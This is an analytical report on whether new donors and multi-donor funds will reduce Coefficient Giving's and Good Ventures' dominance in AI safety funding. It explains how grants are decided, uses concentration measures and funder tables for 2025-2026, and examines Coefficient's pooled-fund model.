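# Whether new donors and multi-donor funds will end one funder's dominance in AI safety

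## How AI safety work is funded and who decides

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or the pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. AI companies, governments and universities pay for some of this work. Much of the rest is done by small research groups, policy institutes and training programmes that depend on donations. For most of the field's history, the largest share of those donations has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One organisation, Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025), has chosen where their money goes.

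New donors and funds are entering the field. Assessing whether they will end one funder's dominance requires counting separately how many people give, how many decide where the money goes, and how many of those deciders judge independently.

### The path of a dollar

A donor supplies the money, and a grantmaker chooses which projects receive it. People who give small sums usually do both, but the very rich tend to have someone else choose the projects. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, and it works through Coefficient Giving.

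Suppose four researchers want $600,000 to spend two years on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual route. A staff member, called the investigator, typically finds the group before it thinks of applying, talks to its members, and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If they agree the idea deserves a closer look, the investigator spends one to three months on it, asking what the group plans to do and how it would use a larger or smaller sum. This takes about 20 hours of the researchers' time. The investigator then makes the case in writing to the manager and senior leadership, who generally decide within a week or two.

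Internal approval is in practice the decision, although legally the grant does not exist yet. The staff still have to recommend it to whichever entity will pay, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, a charity of Coefficient Giving's own, or an outside body such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The payer runs its own legal checks and can refuse, but more than 99.5% of internally approved grants have been paid, and most of the exceptions were grants that the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024, the money then took a median of 22 days to reach a US nonprofit and 76 days to reach a university abroad.

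So an investigator and a few approvers decide on grants, rather than the donors or the entity that sends the money. Certain senior staff can make grants from a small discretionary pool without the approvers' sign-off. The donors are still involved through board seats. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of the staff work for two legal entities, and Tuna chairs both boards while Moskovitz sits on both.

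### Funds, advisors and legal forms

Donors without a grantmaker of their own can use a multi-donor fund or a donor advisor. A multi-donor fund takes money from several donors and lets one team choose the grants. A donor advisor recommends grants to wealthy clients, who make the final decision. EA Funds, which runs multi-donor funds from within the Centre for Effective Altruism (a charity that promotes the use of evidence to do as much good as possible), argues that most individuals get more done through a fund. It says that people giving alone tend to hear about organisations with communications staff and good networks, which need extra money least, and that they bear nearly the full overhead of every grant. EA Funds concedes that some well-connected donors may do better on their own.

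A donor-advised fund, or DAF, is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately and cannot take the gift back. According to the IRS, the sponsor then has legal control over the money and the donor keeps only "advisory privileges". However, the Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) reports general agreement that donors' recommendations determine the payouts with few exceptions.

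A donor-advised fund (DAF) lets donors delay making grants. A private foundation must distribute 5% of its assets each year, but a DAF has no minimum, and the money "can sit indefinitely" (Fortune, 2024). In the 2020 fiscal year, DAFs paid out an average of 23.8% of the previous year's assets. However, a study by Williams and Kienker, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that 35% of 2,600 DAF accounts at community foundations in Michigan distributed nothing in 2020. A donor may therefore announce a billion-dollar gift to charity years before any researcher receives a grant from it.

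Two sections of the US tax code also affect what a gift can fund. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Gifts to it are deductible, but it may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying can be no substantial part of its work. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) sets out the numerical limits that many such charities can elect to follow. They may spend on lobbying, free of tax, 20% of their first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the remainder, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A policy institute that spends $2 million a year could therefore put $250,000 into lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit, and may campaign so long as campaigning is not its main activity, but the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations* states that gifts to it generally bring no charitable deduction.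 Most of these rules matter little to a group that studies neural networks, but they narrow the choice of funders for a group that wants Congress to pass an AI bill.

### How one couple became the main source

In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna recall that when they founded Good Ventures in 2011, they knew they wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth but had little idea how. Most people told them to follow their passions. They found it more useful to talk with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about iodine deficiency. The deficiency causes intellectual disability, and iodised salt prevents it easily. That contact led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project to look for promising causes of any kind anywhere in the world.

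According to an early post on the Open Philanthropy site, GiveWell and Good Ventures would by default assess a possible grant together, and Good Ventures would make the final decision. If the two disagreed, GiveWell might take the idea to other donors. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* says their project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. It had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by late 2019 and more than $4 billion by mid-2025, across all its causes, including AI. For most of that time, its people worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

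It started small in AI. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that the team named AI risk a priority in March 2015. That August, the team awarded $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute for research proposals on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave more to the same programme, contributing $10 million according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute*.

A year later, the field seemed to have fewer funders. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that the subject would be a major priority and surveyed its other funders. Musk had turned his attention, and significant funding, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Government funders seemed heavily constrained, and other individual donors either gave less or cared about different parts of the problem. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. The same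 year, Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million towards a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, its biggest grant to the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). On this record, the couple owe their position more to arriving early and staying than to competing with rival funders. Karnofsky was already describing senior staff time as scarcer than money.

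Three other funders have operated for years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. Longview Philanthropy has advised major donors since 2018, and its recommendations include projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full. The Long-Term Future Fund, a multi-donor fund that is now closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million and averaging roughly $42,000.

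The number of donors to these funders does not show how widely decisions are shared. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had one donor and twelve evaluators. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of them. More than 2,000 people contributed to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, a public fund that Longview is winding up, but one organisation ran it. Its grants came to a little over $3.5 million.

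A grantmaker may have less freedom in practice than on paper. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), one of the departing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund explains that grants to individuals, to for-profit companies or to work close to policy took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. Over the years, the manager came to consider the charity's constraints when weighing such grants, without anyone having to veto them. A count of refused grants, like the fraction of one percent at Coefficient Giving, would not capture this influence.

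### What dependence does to a research agenda

A research agenda is a line of work defined by a problem and an approach to it. Two examples are interpretability and agent foundations (the attempt to build a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems). Researchers disagree about which agendas will matter, and because the field is young, there is little evidence to settle the question.

Suppose the four interpretability researchers, a year into their grant, come to think that their approach is a dead end. Coefficient Giving's staff usually check in about every six months, and before the money runs out they open a new investigation focused on progress since the last grant and the case for another. If there were a second funder of similar size, the group could change direction and seek money from whichever funder found the new plan convincing. With only one funder, they have to go back to the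 people who approved the old plan and tell them that it failed. It is safer to keep to the agenda that won the grant, even if the funder would have welcomed the change, because the researchers cannot be sure of that beforehand and their salaries depend on the answer. People who have not yet applied for a grant face similar pressure when they choose a topic.

Agendas can also go unfunded because no funder looks for them. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself and only occasionally holds open calls. EA Funds says more generally that much early-stage funding starts from a funder's view of what should exist, which helps ideas someone already has in mind but misses projects nobody thought to request.

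Karnofsky's 2016 case for entering the field, however, rested partly on the view that philanthropy is well placed to give groups steady support over many years, largely for their leadership and mission, without demanding immediate results. A grantee with one patient funder may be freer to change its mind than a grantee with five impatient ones. The worry about dominance is therefore about incentives, and their strength depends on how the dominant funder behaves and what its grantees believe about it.

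### The hopeful argument

Many people expect the incoming money to loosen this dependence. Their reasoning, laid out in full, has six premises:

1. Large new sums will arrive.
2. A good part of them will go to AI safety.
3. The money will not all pass through the existing grantmaker.
4. The new deciders will judge independently.
5. Their judgments will reach research agendas that now go unfunded.
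6. The gains will exceed the costs of having more funders.

Anthropic, an AI company whose founders have pledged most of their equity to charity, went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported that month, and the OpenAI Foundation has begun to give. A listing makes shares easier to sell and give away, but it doesn't mean anyone has donated them, and EA Funds describes the wave of new giving as still to come. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in intended philanthropic spending, with much of the early spending aimed at making the transition to advanced AI go well. Intended spending may not soon become grants, especially when the money can wait in a donor-advised fund, and spending on the transition may include much besides safety research.

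Premises 3 and 4 are about the people who decide what gets funded. A new billionaire who gives through Coefficient Giving adds a donor but no new decision-makers. One who sets up a separate foundation adds decision-makers, but if they trained in the same places as the existing ones and ask the same experts for advice, they may approve and reject the same projects. A researcher turned down by the first funder would then fare no better with the second.

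Premise 5 requires more than disagreement among grantmakers, who could differ over which established group to fund and still all overlook the same unfashionable agenda. It also requires someone to fund, and EA Funds contends that the field most lacks organisations able to hire people and run projects. The last premise is about whether the benefits of having several funders outweigh the drawbacks. Several funders would each investigate the same grantee, grantees would spend more time filling in forms, and a harmful project would need only one willing backer.

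The argument requires every premise to hold, so it is more fragile than it looks. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 26% chance. Little changes if the money never comes, but if it comes and the third or fourth premise fails, the field will be much richer while a researcher with an unpopular idea will still depend on the opinions of the same few people.

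## What counts as dominance and how large it is

A researcher deciding whether to abandon a failing approach needs to know which other funders would pay for a new one. Nobody publishes that directly, so people who argue about concentration in AI safety funding rely on figures that are easier to find. There are at least four ways to measure dominance, and they can give different results for the same field in the same year.

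### Four measures

The simplest measure of dominance is the largest funder's share of total funding. If AI safety receives $100 million in a year and one funder supplies $60 million, its share is 60%. This measure doesn't show how the other 40% is divided. It could come from a single funder able to take over most grants in the field, or from forty small donors, none of whom could pay for a research team.

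The effective number of funders takes the rest of the field into account. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share. If five funders supply 60, 15, 10, 10 and 5% of the money, the squares are 0.36, 0.0225, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.405, so the effective number is about 2.5. Funding is then as concentrated as it would be with about two and a half funders of equal size. Economists use the same sum of squares, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure concentration in markets. This sum is also the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder, which here is 40.5%.

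Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones. If one funder supplies 60% of the money, the effective number of funders is at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8, even if thousands of people supply the rest. New small funds can therefore raise this number only slightly unless the largest funder's share falls.

Both measures describe the whole field, so they don't show how much each grantee depends on the largest funder. Imagine ten research groups with equal budgets and a funder that provides 60% of the money. That funder might cover 60% of every group's budget, so that each group has other backers who already know its work. It might instead cover the whole budget of six groups and give the other four nothing, leaving those six with no other backer. The effective number could be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires a third measure, the funder's share of each grantee's budget.

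Budget shares can mislead too. A group that gets 80% of its money from one funder may be safe if other funders stayed away only because its work was already paid for. A group that gets 30% may have to close if nobody else will cover that 30%. In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors proposed a test that deals with this: if a grantee's main funder walked away, could anyone else step in as its majority funder? The adviser's answer, for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, is no. (The adviser also runs a fund that could gain if donors spread their money more widely, and says so.)

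The replacement test comes closest to the researcher's problem, so this report uses it to judge whether a funder is dominant. But it is the hardest test to apply, because it concerns something that has not happened. The evidence has to be indirect, such as how much money other funders have to give and whether a group that loses its main grant can apply to them.

### How much each funder gives

Discussions of dominance usually start from two estimates made before 2025 by an evaluator of applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The evaluator estimated that Good Ventures provided over half of philanthropic AI safety funding, and that even groups eligible for its money often got 80% of their funding from it. Other groups, including many think tanks outside the United States and most work on agent foundations, were ineligible or fell below Good Ventures' bar. The evaluator guessed that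 many of these groups had access to only about a quarter of the available money and faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high. The evaluator based these figures on impressions from reading many applications and published no calculation to support them.

Better data are now available from Manifund, a platform where people post projects and donors fund them in public. Its grants database, Trace, covered $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders by November 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates yearly totals for thirteen of the main funders. The table gives these estimates as of November 1, 2026, in millions of dollars.

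| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 100 | Its own upper limit, all causes |
| Astralis Foundation (UK-based, pools several donors' money) | unknown | 100 | Plan in a job posting |
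| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons (grant rounds shared by several donors) | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, or AISTOF (multi-donor fund) | 15 | 40 | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences (foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, extrapolated |
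| GTR AI Safety Fund (financed by investor Jan Beckers) | unknown | 10 | Pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, extrapolated |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | Money left when the fund closed |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Even the 2025 column contains guesses. AISTOF publishes no yearly totals, so its $15 million is an estimate, and Trace can itemise only 9% of the money it attributes to the fund. Trace's 2026 figure for AISTOF is $25 million, well below the $40 million in the table. Manifund calls Trace's totals for funders that don't report their donations "best guesses". *Announcing Trace* says they are included because a guess is more helpful than nothing.

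Longview's 2026 figure has already changed once. The first version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from summer 2026, put it at $350 million. Longview's website had given a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million by June. Doubling the $177 million difference to cover a full year gives roughly $350 million, which assumes that all the money added to the total had moved in those six months and that the second half of the year would match the first. Manifund later switched to $200 million, the aim Longview had named when recruiting staff. No page on Longview's site now states a target for 2026. The 2025 figure, over $60 million, comes from a member of Longview's staff. A later job posting gave $75 million, but that covered all of Longview's causes.

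Coefficient's two figures measure slightly different things. The $409 million is the sum of grants published under two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a narrower series, for technical safety, security and building up the field: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a forecast of more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures exclude biosecurity and count commitments, some of which cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and the research organisation Epoch AI $68 million over three. A billion dollars committed in 2026 will therefore fund a good deal of work in 2027 and 2028.

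Some of the other totals include money for causes besides AI safety. About $29 million of the $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 went to AI work. Macroscopic's limit of $100 million also covers animal welfare and what it calls reason and democracy. Both figures therefore overstate how much the smaller funders give to AI safety and make the field look less concentrated than it is.

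### Counting the people who decide

Coefficient's share of the money falls from 72% in the 2025 column to 54% in the 2026 column. The effective number of grantmakers, which is the number of equal-sized grantmakers that would produce the same concentration, rises from 1.8 to 3.0.

Most of that change disappears when the comparison covers only the eight funders with a positive figure for 2025. Among them, the effective number goes from 1.8 to just under 2.0, and Coefficient still has 70% of the money in 2026. The seven smaller funders expect to give 2.8 times as much as in 2025, but Coefficient expects to give 2.4 times as much, so the proportions barely change. Nearly all of the overall rise comes from the five funders that the table lists at zero or unknown for 2025.

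The OpenAI Foundation matters most among those five, and its figure is among the least certain. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. It had not published a list of those grants by November 1. The effective number for 2026 is 2.4 without the foundation, or 2.8 if it is counted at $130 million instead of $250 million. The Astralis Foundation is not really new. It had already deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so the 2025 column probably exaggerates how concentrated the field was that year.

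Other doubts about the table matter less. Replacing the $409 million for Coefficient with Coefficient's own narrower figure of $351 million raises the 2025 result from 1.8 to 2.0. Putting Longview back at $350 million raises the 2026 result from 3.0 to 3.3.

Double counting hardly affects the result either. BlueDot makes grants partly with money from Coefficient. AISTOF sent $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, and it gave EA Funds roughly another million to start the fund that replaces it. Taking BlueDot out of the table and removing the other overlaps still leaves an effective number of 3.0.

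A field can also lose a second large funder quickly. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave AI safety an estimated $20 million to $32 million between February and August. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. The effective number for these four funders was about 2. FTX went bankrupt in November, and without its fund the number would have been 1.3. The rise expected in 2026 is spread over more funders, but more than half of it would disappear if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing.

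### Counting the people who give

The same formula can be applied to donors, to the extent that they are known. The biggest unknown is how much of Coefficient Giving's AI funding comes from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from these outside donors, but does not report how much of the outside money went to AI. If it went to AI in the same proportion as the rest, outside donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient's AI grants. It could also have gone almost entirely to other causes, such as global health.

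The next table counts Moskovitz and Tuna as one donor. For 2026, it also adds two sums from Moskovitz to what they give through Coefficient. The first is the $29 million he supplied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which had two funders for the first time that year. Tallinn supplied the other $34.1 million. The second is the roughly $5 million Moskovitz had offered for the first round of Lightcone Commons when it launched. Tallinn is also backing Lightcone Commons, and at launch had offered $10 million on condition that others matched it.

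| Effective number | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Donors, if Moskovitz and Tuna supply all of Coefficient's AI money | 1.8–1.9 | 2.9–3.0 |
| Donors, if others supply a fifth of Coefficient's AI money | 2.7–2.9 | 4.0–4.5 |

The figures are ranges because several funds don't name their donors or say how much each one gave. The lower figure treats each fund's unknown donors as one person, and the higher figure treats them as many small donors. Both figures treat Astralis as having many donors, since it reports well over a dozen, none of them dominant.

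The assumption about how much Coefficient's outside donors contribute affects the calculation most. If they supply a fifth of its AI money, Moskovitz and Tuna provided about 58% of the 2025 total, while Coefficient chose where 72% of it went. Counting grantmakers would then understate the number of donors in the field, and some of those donors would have let the organisation that was already the largest decide where their money went. The old estimate that Good Ventures supplied over half of the money holds for 2025 under either assumption.

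Moskovitz's $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, gives evaluators outside Coefficient a say over some of the main donor's money, without adding another large donor to the field. A researcher whom Coefficient has turned down can be considered again there. If Moskovitz stopped funding AI safety altogether, the field would lose that money as well as the grants from Coefficient.

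### What a single grantee depends on

No public dataset breaks down the budgets of AI safety groups by funder, so the claim that many get 80% from one source remains untested across the field. Individual cases can be checked, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research and runs workshops for the field, looks like an exception. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced a year of commitments from "a diverse group of leading organizations" and named five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum supports. It said diversified funding would help it withstand changes in the funding environment.

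The announcement does not list how much each supporter gave. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that collects grant records, lists two grants from Coefficient to FAR.AI in 2025, $6.7 million in April and $29 million in September. Their total of $35.7 million could account for all of the "over $30 million". Two of the other supporters are unlikely to have added much. By Manifund's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended 88 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000, and Schmidt Sciences spread about $10 million over 27 projects, averaging about $370,000. FAR.AI has five named funders, but if these records are right and the other four gave amounts close to these averages, its effective number of funders for the year was a little above one. That would make it more dependent on one source than the groups in the old 80% estimate.

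FAR.AI's finances give it some protection against losing a funder. According to the tax data in Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, it took in $24.3 million in 2024 and spent $8.6 million. That year's surplus could cover almost two more years at the same rate of spending, which gives it time to look for a new funder. Field-wide figures and budget shares don't account for such reserves. But the surplus will cover less time as FAR.AI grows, and it plans to go from 15 researchers to more than 30.

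FAR.AI also makes grants to academics and independent researchers whom experts have nominated. Its *Grantmaking* page says that a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) pays for them. If an academic has one grant from FAR.AI and another from Coefficient, the money for both comes through Coefficient, even though the academic seems to have two funders and different people may well have judged the two applications.

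BlueDot's funding appears to be more broadly based. Its chief executive says it has raised $71 million, and its largest known grant from Coefficient is $25.6 million over three years, or 36% of that total. Coefficient's true share is higher, because it gave BlueDot another grant in September 2026 to take over a programme for people changing careers, and has not published the amount.

At the other end, Coefficient approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever. Only two other funders in the table, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, expect to give that much to all their AI safety grantees combined. Growing this much can make it harder for a grantee to replace its main funder, even while funding across the field becomes less concentrated. A group that spends $2 million a year might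 find the money elsewhere, but few other funders could sustain it at $30 million a year.

By the replacement test, Coefficient looks easier to replace across the whole field in 2026 than in 2025, but it still looks irreplaceable. In 2025 the other funders in the table gave $157 million between them. To replace Coefficient's $409 million and keep funding everything they already supported, they would have had to give 3.6 times as much. In 2026 they expect to give $852 million, and they would have to give 2.2 times that to replace Coefficient's $1 billion as well.

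The gap is wider for a group that has to look for money, because most large funders choose their own grantees. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but does not respond to most of them. Six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient runs open calls on some topics and has invited founders to propose new organisations, but these don't help a group it has just dropped. By this test, Coefficient is still a dominant funder in 2026.

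### Money outside the table

The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A rough estimate from 2023 put this at $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplied the likely number of safety staff by about twice a typical salary, to allow for overheads. The present figure is surely much larger, because the companies have grown a great deal since then. Including this spending would make Coefficient's share of the field look smaller, but a nonprofit that lost its grant could not apply for this money. Individual researchers could take jobs at the companies, though the new employer would decide whether they could continue the same research.

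Companies also support some outside research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The data company Mercor has set aside $5 million for safety research at American and British institutions. The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's five named supporters, announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down.

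Governments are a more plausible replacement, at least for universities. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly offer universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and control. But the main funder sometimes contributes to public programmes. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety over 2023 and 2024. Adding another $100 million a year from small sources like these to the table would raise the 2026 effective number from 3.0 to about 3.4.

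Unpublished grants could change the result in either direction. As of mid-October, Coefficient Giving's public database listed $287 million for 2026 under the two relevant funds, but Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The grants to Resolution and Redwood were missing from the list. Published entries also change. The 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

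Counting undisclosed private gifts made directly to research groups would lower Coefficient's share, but their total is unknown. For that share to fall below half in 2025, other donors would have needed to give $252 million more than the table lists, which is 1.6 times the table's total for all other funders.

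## Coefficient Giving's multi-donor model

Coefficient Giving expects to give more to AI safety in 2026 than the other main funders combined, but that money need not all come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Since late 2025, Coefficient has been inviting other wealthy people to give through it. If enough of them accept, its grantmaking team may come to depend less on the couple, but it could also control more of the field's money.

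### What changed in November 2025

On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds. The programmes had been internal divisions, each spending mostly Good Ventures' money on one cause. The funds do the same work but also accept money from other donors. Coefficient Giving said at the time that each fund has its own page, which lists the contributors who agree to be named. Two funds already pooled money from multiple donors. The Lead Exposure Action Fund had raised over $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning, and the Abundance and Growth Fund had over $120 million to speed up economic growth and scientific progress.

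Most of the AI work is now in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund. *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, a staff member's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the details. An older programme that trained people and built up the field now divides its work between the AI fund and a second fund for global catastrophic risks, but its team and activities are unchanged. Coefficient kept its method of choosing causes. Good Ventures planned to give more than before, and Coefficient said the new chapter "isn't about replacing that partnership".

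The AI fund is also far bigger than the two pooled funds that came before it. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth a total of $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Outside donors would have to supply $500 million of the $1 billion expected for 2026 to match Good Ventures. That is about two and a half times what they gave through Coefficient to all causes in 2025.

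### From a donor's commitment to a grant

The lead fund is the best-documented example of how Coefficient builds a multi-donor fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds*, the staff began by studying how much harm lead does and how little other philanthropists were spending on the problem. They commissioned new studies where the evidence was thin and made small exploratory grants through GiveWell. The results were better than they had expected. A project in Bangladesh got lead out of turmeric, and a charity in Malawi helped the government ban lead paint. In 2023 the staff began writing a four-year strategy, and over the following year they recruited 12 partners to fund it. Annual funding for the problem rose from under $15 million to over $70 million in the fund's first year.

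So the staff had chosen the problem and tested some solutions before most of the donors joined. But one donor had more influence than that order suggests. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), this donor had independently decided to work on lead and proposed the pooled fund.

Donors choose which cause to support, so one could pick the AI fund, the farm animal fund or neither. Coefficient's staff accept that these choices may shift the spread of money across causes away from what they would think best. The shift could be smaller than it looks, because Good Ventures can adjust its own giving. If outsiders gave $100 million to global health and Good Ventures moved $100 million of its own from health to AI, health's total would stay the same and AI would gain $100 million, as if the outsiders had given to AI.

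Coefficient's leadership sets overall budgets. According to GiveWell, Coefficient's board approved the decision to set aside money for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Tuna and Moskovitz hold two of the four seats on each of Coefficient's two main boards.

The staff then choose the grants. An investigator finds a group and makes the case for funding it. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that a typical AI or biosecurity grant now needs active sign-off from only one other person, after a reform meant to speed up decisions. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. The outside donor seems to have no part in this step. Coefficient offers a separate service to donors who "want to make individual grant decisions themselves", which implies that members of a pool don't make them.

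Finally, a legal entity has to pay the grant. As of May 2025, Coefficient's own public charity held the multi-donor funds, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Paying entities hardly ever refuse, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells grantees that if one does, there is almost always another way to fund them.

The donor with $10 million can therefore say no before paying in, and again when deciding whether to give more. In between, the investigator and whoever signs off decide how the money is spent.

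Some pooled funds let donors help decide where the money goes. *Collaboration and Pooled Funding* (Stanford PACS, 2020) describes two examples. Blue Meridian Partners, a $1.7 billion fund for young people and families in poverty, gives one vote on investments to each partner who contributes at least $50 million over five years. At Co-Impact, which funds health and education, six core partners set the strategy and select the grants, and the other donors have less say. Coefficient's descriptions of its funds don't mention a donor vote. A billionaire who joins its AI fund mainly adds money to the field, rather than another decision-maker as they would on Blue Meridian's terms.

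### How much outside money has come in

Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through Coefficient in 2024. Their 2025 total had already more than doubled that by the time of the renaming, according to Coefficient Giving's press release (2025). Over the full year, outside donors supplied roughly a fifth of everything Coefficient gave away.

*Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), an Associated Press story that ran in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, says outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, most of it to global health. Coefficient has published no figure for AI, but if more than half of the money went to global health, less than about $150 million was left for AI, farm animals, economic growth and everything else combined.

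The earlier counts of donors assumed that outsiders supply either none of Coefficient's AI money or a fifth of it. A fifth would have been about $100 million over 2024 and 2025. That is possible, but only if about two-thirds of the outside money that didn't go to global health went to AI. The true share is probably lower, which would mean Moskovitz and Tuna supplied more than four-fifths of Coefficient's AI grants.

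The number of donors doesn't show how much of the money comes from Good Ventures either. Granted AI, a site that lists grants for applicants, describes the funding for Coefficient's call for AI governance projects as coming from Good Ventures and over 20 philanthropists, but those philanthropists could together supply half of the money or 2% of it.

Outside money may also grow while its share falls. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Outsiders would have to double their giving, to $400 million, to keep their one-fifth share. The main donors are also giving faster. On November 30, 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures brought their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations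 for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) attributes the overall increase in giving primarily to Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster.

### Why an outside dollar might do more good

Six weeks before the renaming, the organisation made its case to new donors in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It offered four reasons to give:

- Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. Some conservative groups working on AI policy are an example.
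- Policy groups need varied backers, because the source of their money affects whom they can persuade. A right-of-centre group benefits from funders who are recognisably right of centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.
- Good Ventures and Coefficient account for a concentrated share of the field's funding, so other funders can correct their blind spots. Coefficient admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical work, and was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some.
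- The field is small for the size of the risk. Philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, which Coefficient put at about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024.

The climate comparison implies that AI safety received between $450 million and $750 million in 2024. That range is hard to reconcile with the estimate of $566 million for the main funders in 2025, when Coefficient's own AI giving doubled. Coefficient may have been counting a wider field.

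These reasons led to Coefficient's best-known claim, that the grants it can recommend to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. "Marginal" here means the last dollar Good Ventures spends, which goes to the weakest grant it still thinks worth making.

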